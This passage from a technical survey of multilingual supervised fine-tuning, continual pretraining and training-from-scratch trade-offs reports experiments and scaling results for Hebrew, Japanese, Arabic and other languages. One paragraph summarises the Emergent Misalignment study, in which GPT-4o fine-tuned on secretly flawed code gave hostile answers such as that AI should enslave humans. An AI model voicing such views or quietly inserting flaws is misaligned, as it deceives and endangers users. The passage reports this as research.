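| Base model | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| SFT in English only | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| SFT with 90% English and 10% other languages | 98.3 | 78.2 |

English-only SFT made the model worse at staying in the user's language, and replacing a tenth of the mixture with data in other languages almost removed the problem. Five examples in the prompt worked as well as training, though none was in the language being tested. SFT therefore brought out an ability the base model already had. The extra languages did not help when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, probably because that task mostly requires following an English instruction.

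The effect of an unsuitable SFT mixture can be much larger. In five languages that don't use the Latin alphabet and Vietnamese, which uses it with many accents, the base version of Llama 2 70B passed 98.5% of the time and Meta's chat version only 6.0%. The base model's score overstates its usefulness, since it can pass by continuing a question in the same language instead of answering it. Meta had largely fixed the problem by Llama 3.1, whose 70B chat model passed 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages.

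In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 4,640 instructions and responses, translated as needed into 11 languages. Replacing 40 English examples with examples spread across the 11 languages, about four per language, substantially improved answers in those languages. When they used only five languages besides English, answers also improved in six languages that were absent from the SFT data. They measured improvement by having a larger PaLM 2 model compare pairs of answers, and its choices agreed with people's about 75% to 80% of the time.

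When fine-tuned on a single language and prompted in another, PaLM 2 almost always answered in the language of the prompt. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 such answers and found that 239 did so. They attribute this to PaLM 2's pretraining on hundreds of languages.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, ran a similar experiment on models pretrained mostly on English, chiefly Llama 2 7B. They started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 of them for each language they added. Answers became much more helpful in most languages once the mixture contained two or three languages, and adding more made little difference, even when the language being tested was added. Part of the gain came from the scoring rule, which gave any answer in the wrong language the lowest score. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is just a letter,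 adding languages gave no consistent improvement, so SFT had changed the language of the answers more than the model's understanding of the questions.

Pretraining limited these gains. Multilingual SFT worked for languages such as Bulgarian and Slovenian, which had a few hundred million tokens or more in Llama 2's pretraining data, but failed for Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which appeared there only in trace amounts. In these three languages, the model mostly answered in the right language, but most of its answers were nonsense. A 70-billion-parameter version did better, though still poorly.

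Later work on wrong-language answers is consistent with this. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 8B often switched to English, while a version tuned on multilingual instructions almost never did. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B switched languages and found a token in the right language among the model's three most likely choices 99.3% of the time, so the wording was available but had too low a probability. The mixture can also cause the problem. *CC-Tuning* (2025) traces frequent wrong-language answers to a training method whose prompts and responses are often in different languages.

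### New facts

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a new format more easily than new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples whose answers the models did not already know. The models learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with their existing knowledge. Their false answers to other questions increased roughly linearly with the number of new facts they learned.

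A likely explanation is that such examples, along with teaching a fact, train the model to answer confidently when it has no basis for the answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that supports two versions of this idea. In one study, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data. In another, the model became more likely to produce newly learned names even in unrelated contexts.

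The models eventually learned the new facts, so SFT can add facts, but it does so slowly and makes the model less reliable. Stopping early should avoid much of the harm, because the model learns the familiar examples first, but it would also leave most of the new facts unlearned. When a team writes SFT data in a new language such as Basque, responses full of local history that the model has never encountered may teach it to invent local history. It is safer to put those facts into the continual pretraining data, where many documents can present the same fact in different ways, and to use SFT to train the model to retrieve them.

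### Hebrew with and without continual pretraining

A direct comparison of CPT with SFT would start from one base model, give each method the same Hebrew data and use the same tests. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, but its tests differ between the methods. The experiments used two mixture-of-experts models of about 30 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. In both models, the router selects from 128 experts in each layer that has them. Both received CPT on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. A second version of Nemotron received SFT on Hebrew-enriched data without prior CPT.

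These are the scores of the base models on Hebrew tests before and after CPT:

| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Nemotron before | Nemotron after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 69.6 | 62.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Question answering | 55.5 | 61.0 | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Sentiment | 68.8 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Winograd (resolving pronouns) | 61.0 | 60.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 55.4 | 62.7 | 33.1 | 33.6 |
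| Israeli trivia | 61.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Average | 61.9 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 68.0 |

Nearly all of Nemotron's average gain comes from Israeli trivia, because the changes on the other five tests almost cancel out. This fits the view that continual pretraining is a better way to add facts, but Qwen3's trivia score fell after training on the same kind of mixture. Nemotron was pretrained on much less Hebrew, so it may have had more left to learn.

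Bar Joseph and colleagues compared the SFT-only version with NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned model on five Hebrew tests. The score rose from 60 to 72 in school mathematics, from 42 to 53.1 on Israel's university entrance test and from 60 to 62 on MMLU. It fell from 90 to 89 on science questions and from 70 to 52 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The average rose from 64.4 to 65.6. They conclude that CPT gives more consistent gains, whereas SFT alone improves some abilities at the expense of others. The scores are weak evidence for this contrast, because the two versions had different tests and baselines, and the CPT scores also rose on some tests and fell on others.

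Their measurements of the routers allow a closer comparison, because they applied the same ones to every model. Usage entropy measures how evenly a layer spreads its tokens over the experts:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{128}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*. The maximum is 7 bits, when all experts receive equal shares. In both base models, the entropy for Hebrew dropped sharply in the last layers, which means that a few experts handled most of the Hebrew, while English stayed more evenly spread. Bar Joseph and colleagues call this routing collapse and attribute it to the small amount of Hebrew in pretraining.

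They also classified each expert by comparing its average routing weights *a* for the two languages:

$$\text{LSI}=\frac{a_{\text{Hebrew}}-a_{\text{English}}}{a_{\text{Hebrew}}+a_{\text{English}}}$$

An expert counts as shared if this index is between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | Hebrew experts | English experts | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after CPT | 22 | 19 | 87 |
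| Nemotron, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after SFT alone | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Nemotron, after CPT | 0 | 1 | 127 |

In Nemotron, SFT alone produced most of the change that CPT did. It also corrected the collapse in the last layers, though CPT spread Hebrew more evenly across the experts. In Qwen3, some of the collapse remained even after CPT.

The results for Japanese are less favourable to SFT. Bar Joseph and colleagues examined two published models built on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model with CPT on Japanese text no longer showed the collapse, while the model with SFT alone was almost identical to the base model in the last layers. Different teams trained these models on different data, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

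It is also unclear whether even routing makes a model better. SFT on Nemotron fixed the routing collapse, yet the model's common-sense score fell by 18 points, so a remaining collapse cannot explain the drop. The more even routing is also partly a direct result of an extra training loss that rewards even use of the experts. With this loss switched off, the routing changed much less. In the MoE-LPR experiment described earlier, deliberately sending old and new languages to different experts limited forgetting. The Hebrew study shows that SFT can reorganise a model's routing, but it does not settle whether SFT can replace CPT for learning a language. The nonsensical Icelandic produced in Kew and colleagues' study is better evidence that SFT on a few thousand conversations cannot replace CPT.

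### Conduct

A small amount of SFT data can noticeably change how a model handles sensitive questions. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted a model to answer ethical, political and religious questions in line with Islamic scholarly traditions. Over about a year, seven experts looked for questions that existing models answered poorly by this standard, and wrote or approved about 2,800 better responses. The team mixed these into a general SFT set of 2.94 million examples, or about one in every thousand. The base model was a Gemma 3 4B that had already gone through CPT on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English.

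Three senior experts then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained with the curated responses in 51.3% of judgments and the one trained without them in 14.4%. In the rest, the answers tied or both failed. Adding 5,400 preference pairs gave no statistically significant further gain. Standard tests showed no broad loss of ability.

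The experts who judged the answers had also led the work on the data, and they often disagreed about individual questions. The new questions mostly covered the same topics as the training data. The result shows that one example in a thousand can change a model's answers within a field. It doesn't show that the model has adopted a consistent ethical outlook.

LIMA used even less data, with 1,000 examples that included 13 in which the response fully or partly refused a harmful or offensive request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. A handful of examples can teach a model what a refusal looks like without teaching it reliably when to refuse.

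Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose responses contained a security flaw without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, even though the responses contained the same kind of code.

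This control suggests that the model learned something about the character of the assistant in the examples, not just how to write bad code. That is consistent with the hypothesis that SFT selects from what a model already has, since pretraining text contains many malicious characters, and such a character would write secretly flawed code. If so, "superficial" is a misleading name, because a change that is easy to make can still have serious and widespread effects.

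Accurate training data can also have unintended effects. Laubrock added 2,000 correct judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text to an otherwise identical SFT set. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but in informal chat it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than messages an AI had written. The features that suggest AI authorship in news articles evidently suggest human authorship in chat.

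Attempts to change political refusals in Chinese models also provide evidence about what SFT brings out. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public parameters, refuses many questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, or answers with the government's position. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer such questions. Perplexity reported that the new model answered them and that its reasoning scores barely changed. Microsoft released its own modified version, MAI-DS-R1, two months later.

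The pretraining data probably covered many of these subjects, in which case the new training reduced refusals more than it added knowledge. But if the pretraining data left out an event or described it in only one way, a model that no longer refuses may invent details or repeat a one-sided account, for the reasons that Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. Someone testing such a model should therefore ask about censored subjects absent from the new training data, and check the facts in the answers as well as count refusals.

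### Which changes need earlier data

Before choosing SFT, a team can put a few good examples in the base model's prompt. If the model then does what the team wants, as Command R did when it had to answer in the right language, a small SFT set will probably make that behaviour the default. This applies to the format and language of answers, much of school mathematics, and willingness to answer or decline particular kinds of question. If the base model writes nonsense in Icelandic or doesn't know an event in Israeli history, Icelandic text or text about the event should be added in pretraining or continual pretraining.

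SFT may still work when a prompt fails, since some of the best scores in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments required far more information than a short prompt contains. A successful prompt is also weaker evidence that SFT will work when the goal is a disposition rather than a format. A prompt can make a base model sound honest for one conversation, but that is little evidence of how SFT on a narrow set of honest answers will affect its behavior elsewhere. Finding that out requires testing the fine-tuned model on subjects the SFT data didn't cover.

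## Adapting an existing model compared with training a new one

When SFT cannot supply what a model is missing, the model needs much more text in the new language. A team can then continue training an existing model or pretrain a new one. The existing model has a head start, so adapting it seems to require less compute, but the head start matters less the longer the training run.

### When a new model overtakes an adapted one

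*ATLAS* (short for adaptive transfer scaling laws; Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026) summarises a study of 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by another member of the team, describes the study at greater length.

The team trained base models on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages. English made up 5% of this text, and other widely used languages made up about 1.4% (14 billion tokens) each. They then continued training a base model on one language, without replay. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the same language from random parameters. They measured both models' loss on unseen text, corrected for the tokenizer.

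The new model starts out guessing, so its loss is high and falls steeply. The adapted model starts much lower and improves slowly. The crossover is the number of tokens at which the two losses are equal, and beyond it the new model is better. These are the crossovers for models with 2 billion parameters, in billions of tokens:

| English | Japanese | Portuguese | German | Russian | Vietnamese | Spanish | Chinese |
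|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 145 | 148 | 160 | 189 | 234 | 239 | 283 |

Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, yet their crossovers are 91 billion tokens apart. When two loss curves meet at a shallow angle, a small change in either loss can make them cross much earlier or later, so the figures for single languages are probably rough.

Kudugunta has no clear explanation for why the new model eventually outperforms the adapted one. The adapted model may still use some of its capacity for the other 419 languages. However, Wang and colleagues' work on loss curves suggests the two models' losses should converge, which would make the new model's eventual lead small.

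### The crossover in computing terms

Researchers usually estimate the computation in a training run as

$$C=6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. The two models in each comparison have the same size, so equal numbers of tokens also mean equal computation.

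The ATLAS team fitted a curve to the crossovers of ten languages at several model sizes. It gives the amount of computation at which a new model catches up:

$$C=1{,}113{,}708\times N^{1.65}$$

For 2 billion parameters, this is about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Dividing by 6*N*, or 12 billion operations per token, gives a crossover of 206 billion tokens, near the middle of the range in the table.

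The team has published the formula in inconsistent forms. The curve in Kudugunta's dissertation is labeled 10,283,128 × *N*<sup>1.54</sup>, which gives 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about 180 billion tokens, and also fits the table. But the caption under the curve has the same coefficient with an exponent of 1.65. That version gives 1.9 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the highest crossover the team observed, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

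The estimates from the two plausible versions differ more as models grow. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the crossover is at roughly 380 billion tokens in one and 510 billion in the other. In both, a larger model needs more text before training a new one works better than adapting an existing one.

For most languages, the amount of available text is a much tighter limit than computing power. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 72 days, and 64 of them would need little more than a day. But the corpus behind ATLAS contains only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili, and Elhady and colleagues had fewer than 5 billion tokens of Basque. Even the corpus's 125 billion Chinese tokens would have to be repeated more than twice to reach the Chinese crossover, and the fitted formula makes no allowance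 for repetition, as Kudugunta acknowledges. A team working with Basque or Swahili can therefore treat the crossover as out of reach.

The comparison also leaves out the skills in English, mathematics and code that most users expect, which the new model lacks because it was trained on only one language. A stronger base model would presumably delay the crossover, and current open models were trained on many times more than 1 trillion tokens. Longpre and Ebrahimi present the result as a rule of thumb whose thresholds depend on the base model and its mixture.

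### What it costs to share a model

If a team wants a new model to serve several languages, those languages compete for its capacity. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. The ATLAS team measured it by training on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and comparing the results with models for a single language. They fitted

$$L(K,N,D_t)=L_\infty+\frac{A\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

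where *K* is the number of languages and *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of tokens in the language being tested. The positive exponent in the second term means that every added language takes up some capacity. The negative exponent in the third means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others teach the model something useful.

From this law, the team worked out the cheapest way to multiply the number of languages by *r* without raising the loss in any of them:

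$$\frac{N'}{N}=r^{0.243},\qquad \frac{D'_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{total}}}=r^{0.728},\qquad \frac{C'}{C}=r^{0.970}$$

Doubling the number of languages requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total, or 83% as much text per language. Computation rises by a factor of 1.96, so training one shared model takes about as much computation as training two separate ones.

Adding a single language to a large collection takes much less computation. Going from 50 languages to 51 would raise the total by about 2%, so a developer who is already pretraining a multilingual model can include Basque with little extra computation if enough text exists. The law assumes equal shares for all languages, though, and a real corpus has far more English than Basque.

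The choice of companion languages matters as well. The team's transfer score compares a model trained on a target language alone with one trained on equal parts of the target and a second language:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2d-d_{\text{two}}}{d}$$

Here *d* is the number of tokens the single-language model has seen, 42 billion in the main experiments, and *d*<sub>two</sub> is the total that the two-language model needs to reach the same loss. A score of zero means the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. At a score of 0.5, it needs 63 billion.

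English was among the five most helpful languages to train alongside the target for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and Ebrahimi report that sharing a script or a language family is the best predictor of a good score, with Malay gaining most from Indonesian and Arabic from Hebrew. But the average score is negative even for languages that share a script (−0.23, compared with −0.39 for those that don't). At −0.23, the two-language model needs about 12% more text in the target language than a model trained on that language alone. This is compatible with the small benefit in the law above, because the score also reflects the capacity that the second language takes up. Larger models had better scores.

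Transfer between languages often runs in only one direction, so a language that helps a model learn Vietnamese may gain nothing from Vietnamese. The ATLAS team measured fewer than a hundred language pairs directly and estimated the rest from the effect of training a multilingual model on one language at a time. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, proposed an earlier law in which the loss for each language family depends only on that family's own share of the data. Because ATLAS accounts for transfer between languages, it predicted held-out runs considerably better than earlier laws did.

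### How much English open models contain

The base models in ATLAS gave dozens of languages equal shares, but the open models that teams usually adapt have trained mostly on English. Few developers publish the exact shares. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having base models generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, starting from nothing but the marker that opens a document. A program then identified the language of every passage. These are the estimated percentages, along with those for Common Crawl, the web archive from which most training corpora come:

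| Source | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japanese developer) | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese developer) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 |

Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose developers did publish the shares, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. The method therefore ranks languages in roughly the right order, but its percentages could be fairly inaccurate. For example, it probably counts passages of code as English.

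By these estimates, Llama 3.1 was pretrained on about 274 billion tokens of Japanese, even though Japanese made up under 2% of its data. That is nearly twice the Japanese crossover that ATLAS found for a small model, so a team that adapts Llama to Japanese is starting with a model that already has extensive training in the language.

### What extra Japanese training buys

Takase and Honda wanted to know whether CPT improves a model more than pretraining does for the same amount of computation. They tested published Japanese models with two kinds of questions. The first were translated from English tests of school mathematics and academic knowledge. The second were written in Japan and were about Japanese culture, history and general knowledge.

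The clearest gains came from Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on another 210 billion tokens of Japanese:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Swallow |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Japanese | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| Academic knowledge in Japanese | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| NIILC (questions on Japan) | 30.7 | 58.3 |
| Japanese part of JMMLU | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| JAQKET (Japanese quiz questions) | 27.5 | 65.5 |
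| Mathematics in English | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Academic knowledge in English | 43.5 | 43.0 |

Swallow's average score rose by 7 points on tests translated into Japanese and by 27 on the cultural tests, with little loss in English. Swallow was also instruction-tuned after continual pretraining, so the new pretraining text may not account for the whole gain.

Other adapted models did less well. A Japanese company built ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 70 billion tokens of Japanese. The new model gained on all three cultural tests, but its score for mathematics in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8. It could still solve the problems when the worked examples in the prompt paired Japanese questions with English solutions, scoring 83.2 compared with 71.2 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But it did badly even on English questions when the solutions had to be in Japanese. The model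 had therefore become worse at writing out solutions in Japanese after Japanese examples.

Takase and Honda then plotted scores against computation for these models and several others. Scores on the translated tests rose with the logarithm of total training computation across all languages, while scores on the cultural tests rose with the logarithm of the computation used for Japanese alone. The adapted models had no efficiency advantage on the cultural tests when only Japanese computation was counted, although they looked remarkably efficient when plotted against total computation. Takase and Honda conclude that CPT is no more efficient than training from scratch, because each gain is about what the extra Japanese training would be expected to produce.

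The evidence for this is loose. The lines they fitted explain only 60% and 57% of the variation in scores, and the models come from different developers with different data, architectures and instruction tuning. The study observes finished models, so it cannot isolate the effect of CPT as an experiment would. Their figures for individual models show how far some of them stray from the trend. Computation is given here as parameters times Japanese tokens, including the Japanese in the base model's pretraining, and the scores are averages:

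| Model | Japanese tokens (billions) | Computation on Japanese (10<sup>21</sup>) | Translated tests | Cultural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 274 | 2.2 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Swallow 8B | 484 | 3.9 | 48.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 144 | 4.6 | 68.6 | 53.7 |
| ABEJA 32B | 214 | 6.8 | 45.5 | 68.0 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B, from scratch | 2,339 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 67.4 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B, from scratch | 911 | 11.8 | 47.3 | 67.1 |

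Swallow has the highest cultural score in the table, though it used a third as much computation on Japanese text as LLM-jp and just over half as much as Sarashina. Adaptation therefore appears to need less computation, though better data could also explain the result. Qwen2.5 used more computation on Japanese text than Swallow but scores 16 points lower. Sarashina, with 3 billion parameters, scores 14 points higher than the unadapted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Japanese culture but 23 points lower on the translated tests. This contrast best supports Takase and Honda's main distinction, that general ability can come from training in any language while knowledge of Japan has to come mostly from Japanese text.

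Takase and Honda argue that developers who rely on translated mathematics tests have little incentive to collect text in languages other than English. A model can improve on these tests without learning more Japanese by working out its answers in English. Doing so raised Gemma 3 27B's score on the Japanese questions from 75.6 to 81.2.

### Who pays for the base model

ATLAS recommends adapting an existing model unless a team has a very large budget, while Takase and Honda find that adaptation saves no computation. ATLAS measures loss, whereas Takase and Honda measure test scores. The studies also count computation differently. ATLAS counts only the tokens used in training after the team downloads the base model, while Takase and Honda include the computation that the base model's developer had already spent on Japanese.

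The ATLAS result would reverse if it counted the computation used to train the base model. Training a base model with 2 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about five times the computation at the crossover. A team that had to train the base model itself, and wanted only one language, would do better to train on that language from the start. Training a base model makes sense if many teams adapt it or if the team needs the other languages too.

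Takase and Honda's result is less discouraging for a team that can download a base model. Swallow's developers trained on 210 billion tokens of Japanese, starting from a Llama model that had already been trained on 274 billion more and had learned a great deal from English. A new model trained with the same computation would have had less than half as much Japanese and almost none of the general training that helps on the translated tests. If Takase and Honda are right, a Japanese token improves a model about as much late in training as early. That counts against the idea that adaptation gets more out of each token, but it supports the premise that late training can attain what early training would have, at least for cultural knowledge.

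Both studies imply that a team with a free base model and less than about 100 billion tokens of text should adapt that model. A developer with several hundred billion tokens and the budget to pretrain could reasonably do either, and may prefer a new model for reasons neither study measures, such as a vocabulary suited to the language.

### Arabic from the start

Arabic has enough text to train a new model. *Jais 2* (2026), a report from an Abu Dhabi university, the chipmaker Cerebras and the company Inception, describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that the team trained from scratch. The training data included 624 billion tokens of Arabic, of which 26 billion came from specially collected sources such as poetry, religious texts and textbooks. The models use a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens built for Arabic and English.

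The Jais team chose the mixture by training smaller models. With the number of tokens held fixed, one part Arabic to two parts English worked well. But that ratio would have left some of their Arabic text unused in the full run, so they tested higher shares of Arabic on a model with 6.7 billion parameters. A ratio of 1 to 1.5 gave better Arabic results than 1 to 1. The final mixture of about 2.2 trillion tokens was 28% Arabic, 40% general English web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text. The team used less Arabic than English web text partly because they wanted what the model learned from English to carry over to Arabic.

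Extending the ATLAS formula gives a rough idea of whether training from scratch was worthwhile. The Arabic corpus is larger than the estimated crossover of 380 to 510 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, but much smaller than the 1.2 to 2.1 trillion estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the formula describes training on one language and the 70-billion estimate is a long extrapolation. The Jais team reports leading results among the open models it tested on two general Arabic benchmarks, but it did not adapt an existing model with the same data and budget for comparison.

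Training from scratch did not remove the need for late changes either. After pretraining, the team ran two passes of CPT on new Arabic and synthetic text, with 50% replay. They wanted to strengthen subjects where the model should excel and to fix weaknesses that appeared only after a first round of instruction tuning.

### A national rule and a commercial shortcut

Some governments want a new model even where adapting one would be cheaper. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five groups of companies to build national models "from scratch" (*5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, The Korea Times, 2025). According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry asked in its guidance for a domestic model whose developers carry out every step from design to pretraining, and ruled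 out fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

The ministry applied the rule strictly in January 2026, when it disqualified Naver Cloud for using an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. The encoder turns images into numbers the language model can process. Naver Cloud's model had passed the benchmark tests, and The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the licence allowed this use of the encoder. But the ministry required teams to start from newly initialised weights, which carry over nothing from another model's training, though they could use open-source tools. By this definition, a model made by CPT on foreign weights would not count as built from scratch, however much CPT it received.

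Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, criticised the rule, telling Digital Today that the important thing is the right to modify and run a model independently, which a suitable open licence can provide. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University supported the ministry's decision, arguing that a model meant for national infrastructure should not depend on foreign technology. By August 2026 three teams remained, and Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because of the performance gap between Korean models and the best in the world. The Korean teams may also have had less data and computing power than the leading developers, so the gap doesn't show that the rule was a mistake.

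The American company Cursor, which makes a programming tool, instead built its coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, describes two phases of training, first CPT to improve the model's knowledge of code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor did not name Kimi K2.5 at launch, which a co-founder later called an oversight, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor was using the model under a commercial agreement.

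Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. Cursor credited the improvement to its first CPT run. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush adds that a lower loss after CPT led to better results from reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

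Starting from an existing model may have saved Cursor only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. A Cursor vice president said that this share came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Cursor's own training took about three times as much computation as the base model had, though the figure does not separate continual pretraining from reinforcement learning. Adding Estonian to Llama 3.1, by contrast, took about 0.3% as many tokens as Llama's pretraining.

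## Whether specialised data works better early or late

A developer who pretrains a new model has to decide when specialised data, such as code, mathematical proofs or chemistry, should enter the run. Many developers save it for the end. The case for starting earlier rests on four claims:

1. A model that has never trained on the specialised data starts with a high loss on it, so late training has to move the parameters further.
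2. Moving the parameters further causes more forgetting.
3. Specialised data is usually scarce. A late stage that consists mostly of it repeats the same text many times in quick succession, and the model overfits.
4. After long pretraining, a model may have become less able to learn anything new.

Replay and a well-chosen learning rate can limit forgetting and overfitting, so those two problems may only make late training less efficient. It would be more serious if the model lost its ability to learn, because no late mixture could then make up for having introduced the specialised data late.

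### Adding code during pretraining

Liu and colleagues pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each. The control models trained only on web text from C4. In the other runs, a specialised source replaced part of the C4 text from a certain point onwards:

| Specialised data | Share of the mixture | Tokens before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 12.6 billion |
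| Mathematics | 12% | 42 billion |
| Instructions | 5% | 84 billion |
| General knowledge and questions | 20% | 84 billion |
| High-quality web text | 20% | 84 billion |

They then fine-tuned every model separately on Python code, school mathematics, science questions and the 1,000 LIMA examples. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the code mixture reached a loss of 1.888 on Python (perplexity 6.6), compared with 2.174 (perplexity 8.8) for the control. The mathematics mixture lowered the loss on school mathematics from 0.942 to 0.851. It also reduced forgetting, with a C4 loss of 3.018 instead of 3.134. Mixtures that did not match the fine-tuning data changed the loss on that data by less than 0.02 in either direction. The gains were largest where the specialised source resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than C4 did.

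The control model had no code collection at all, so this comparison is about whether to include code, not when. To test the alternative of switching to specialised data late, Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on C4 and then on nothing but code. These are the results for 160 million parameters after fine-tuning on Python:

| Pretraining | Code tokens | Loss on Python | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
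| C4 only | None | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code from 83 billion tokens | 45 billion | 2.219 | 5.369 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping general data in the mixture works better than training on specialised data alone. The model trained on pure code did worse even though it saw about twice as much code, so the amount of code can't explain the result. But the two runs differ in both the share of code and the starting point, and either could be responsible. The equivalent comparison for mathematics has the further problem that the model must have gone through the mathematics collection almost twice, since the pure-mathematics stage lasted about 23 billion tokens and the collection held only 12 billion.

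In another experiment, they varied when code was introduced, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into training, and its share of the training data, from 10% to 80%. When code was introduced early, an 80% share gave the lowest loss on code, but at 105 billion tokens it gave a substantially higher loss than a 10% share. Raising the share did not compensate for a delay. Loss was higher with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and higher still with 30% starting at 84 billion. These results are the basis of the plasticity-window hypothesis.

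### A bound on forgetting

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a model can forget during fine-tuning. It extends the approximation given earlier for the effect of one training step on the old loss. Suppose that the gradient of the old loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters move, and let *M* be that limit. One step on the new data then changes the old loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\le-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\frac{M\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$$

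The first term is the earlier approximation, and the second accounts for the curvature of the old loss. Over *K* steps, the total change is the sum of both kinds of term.

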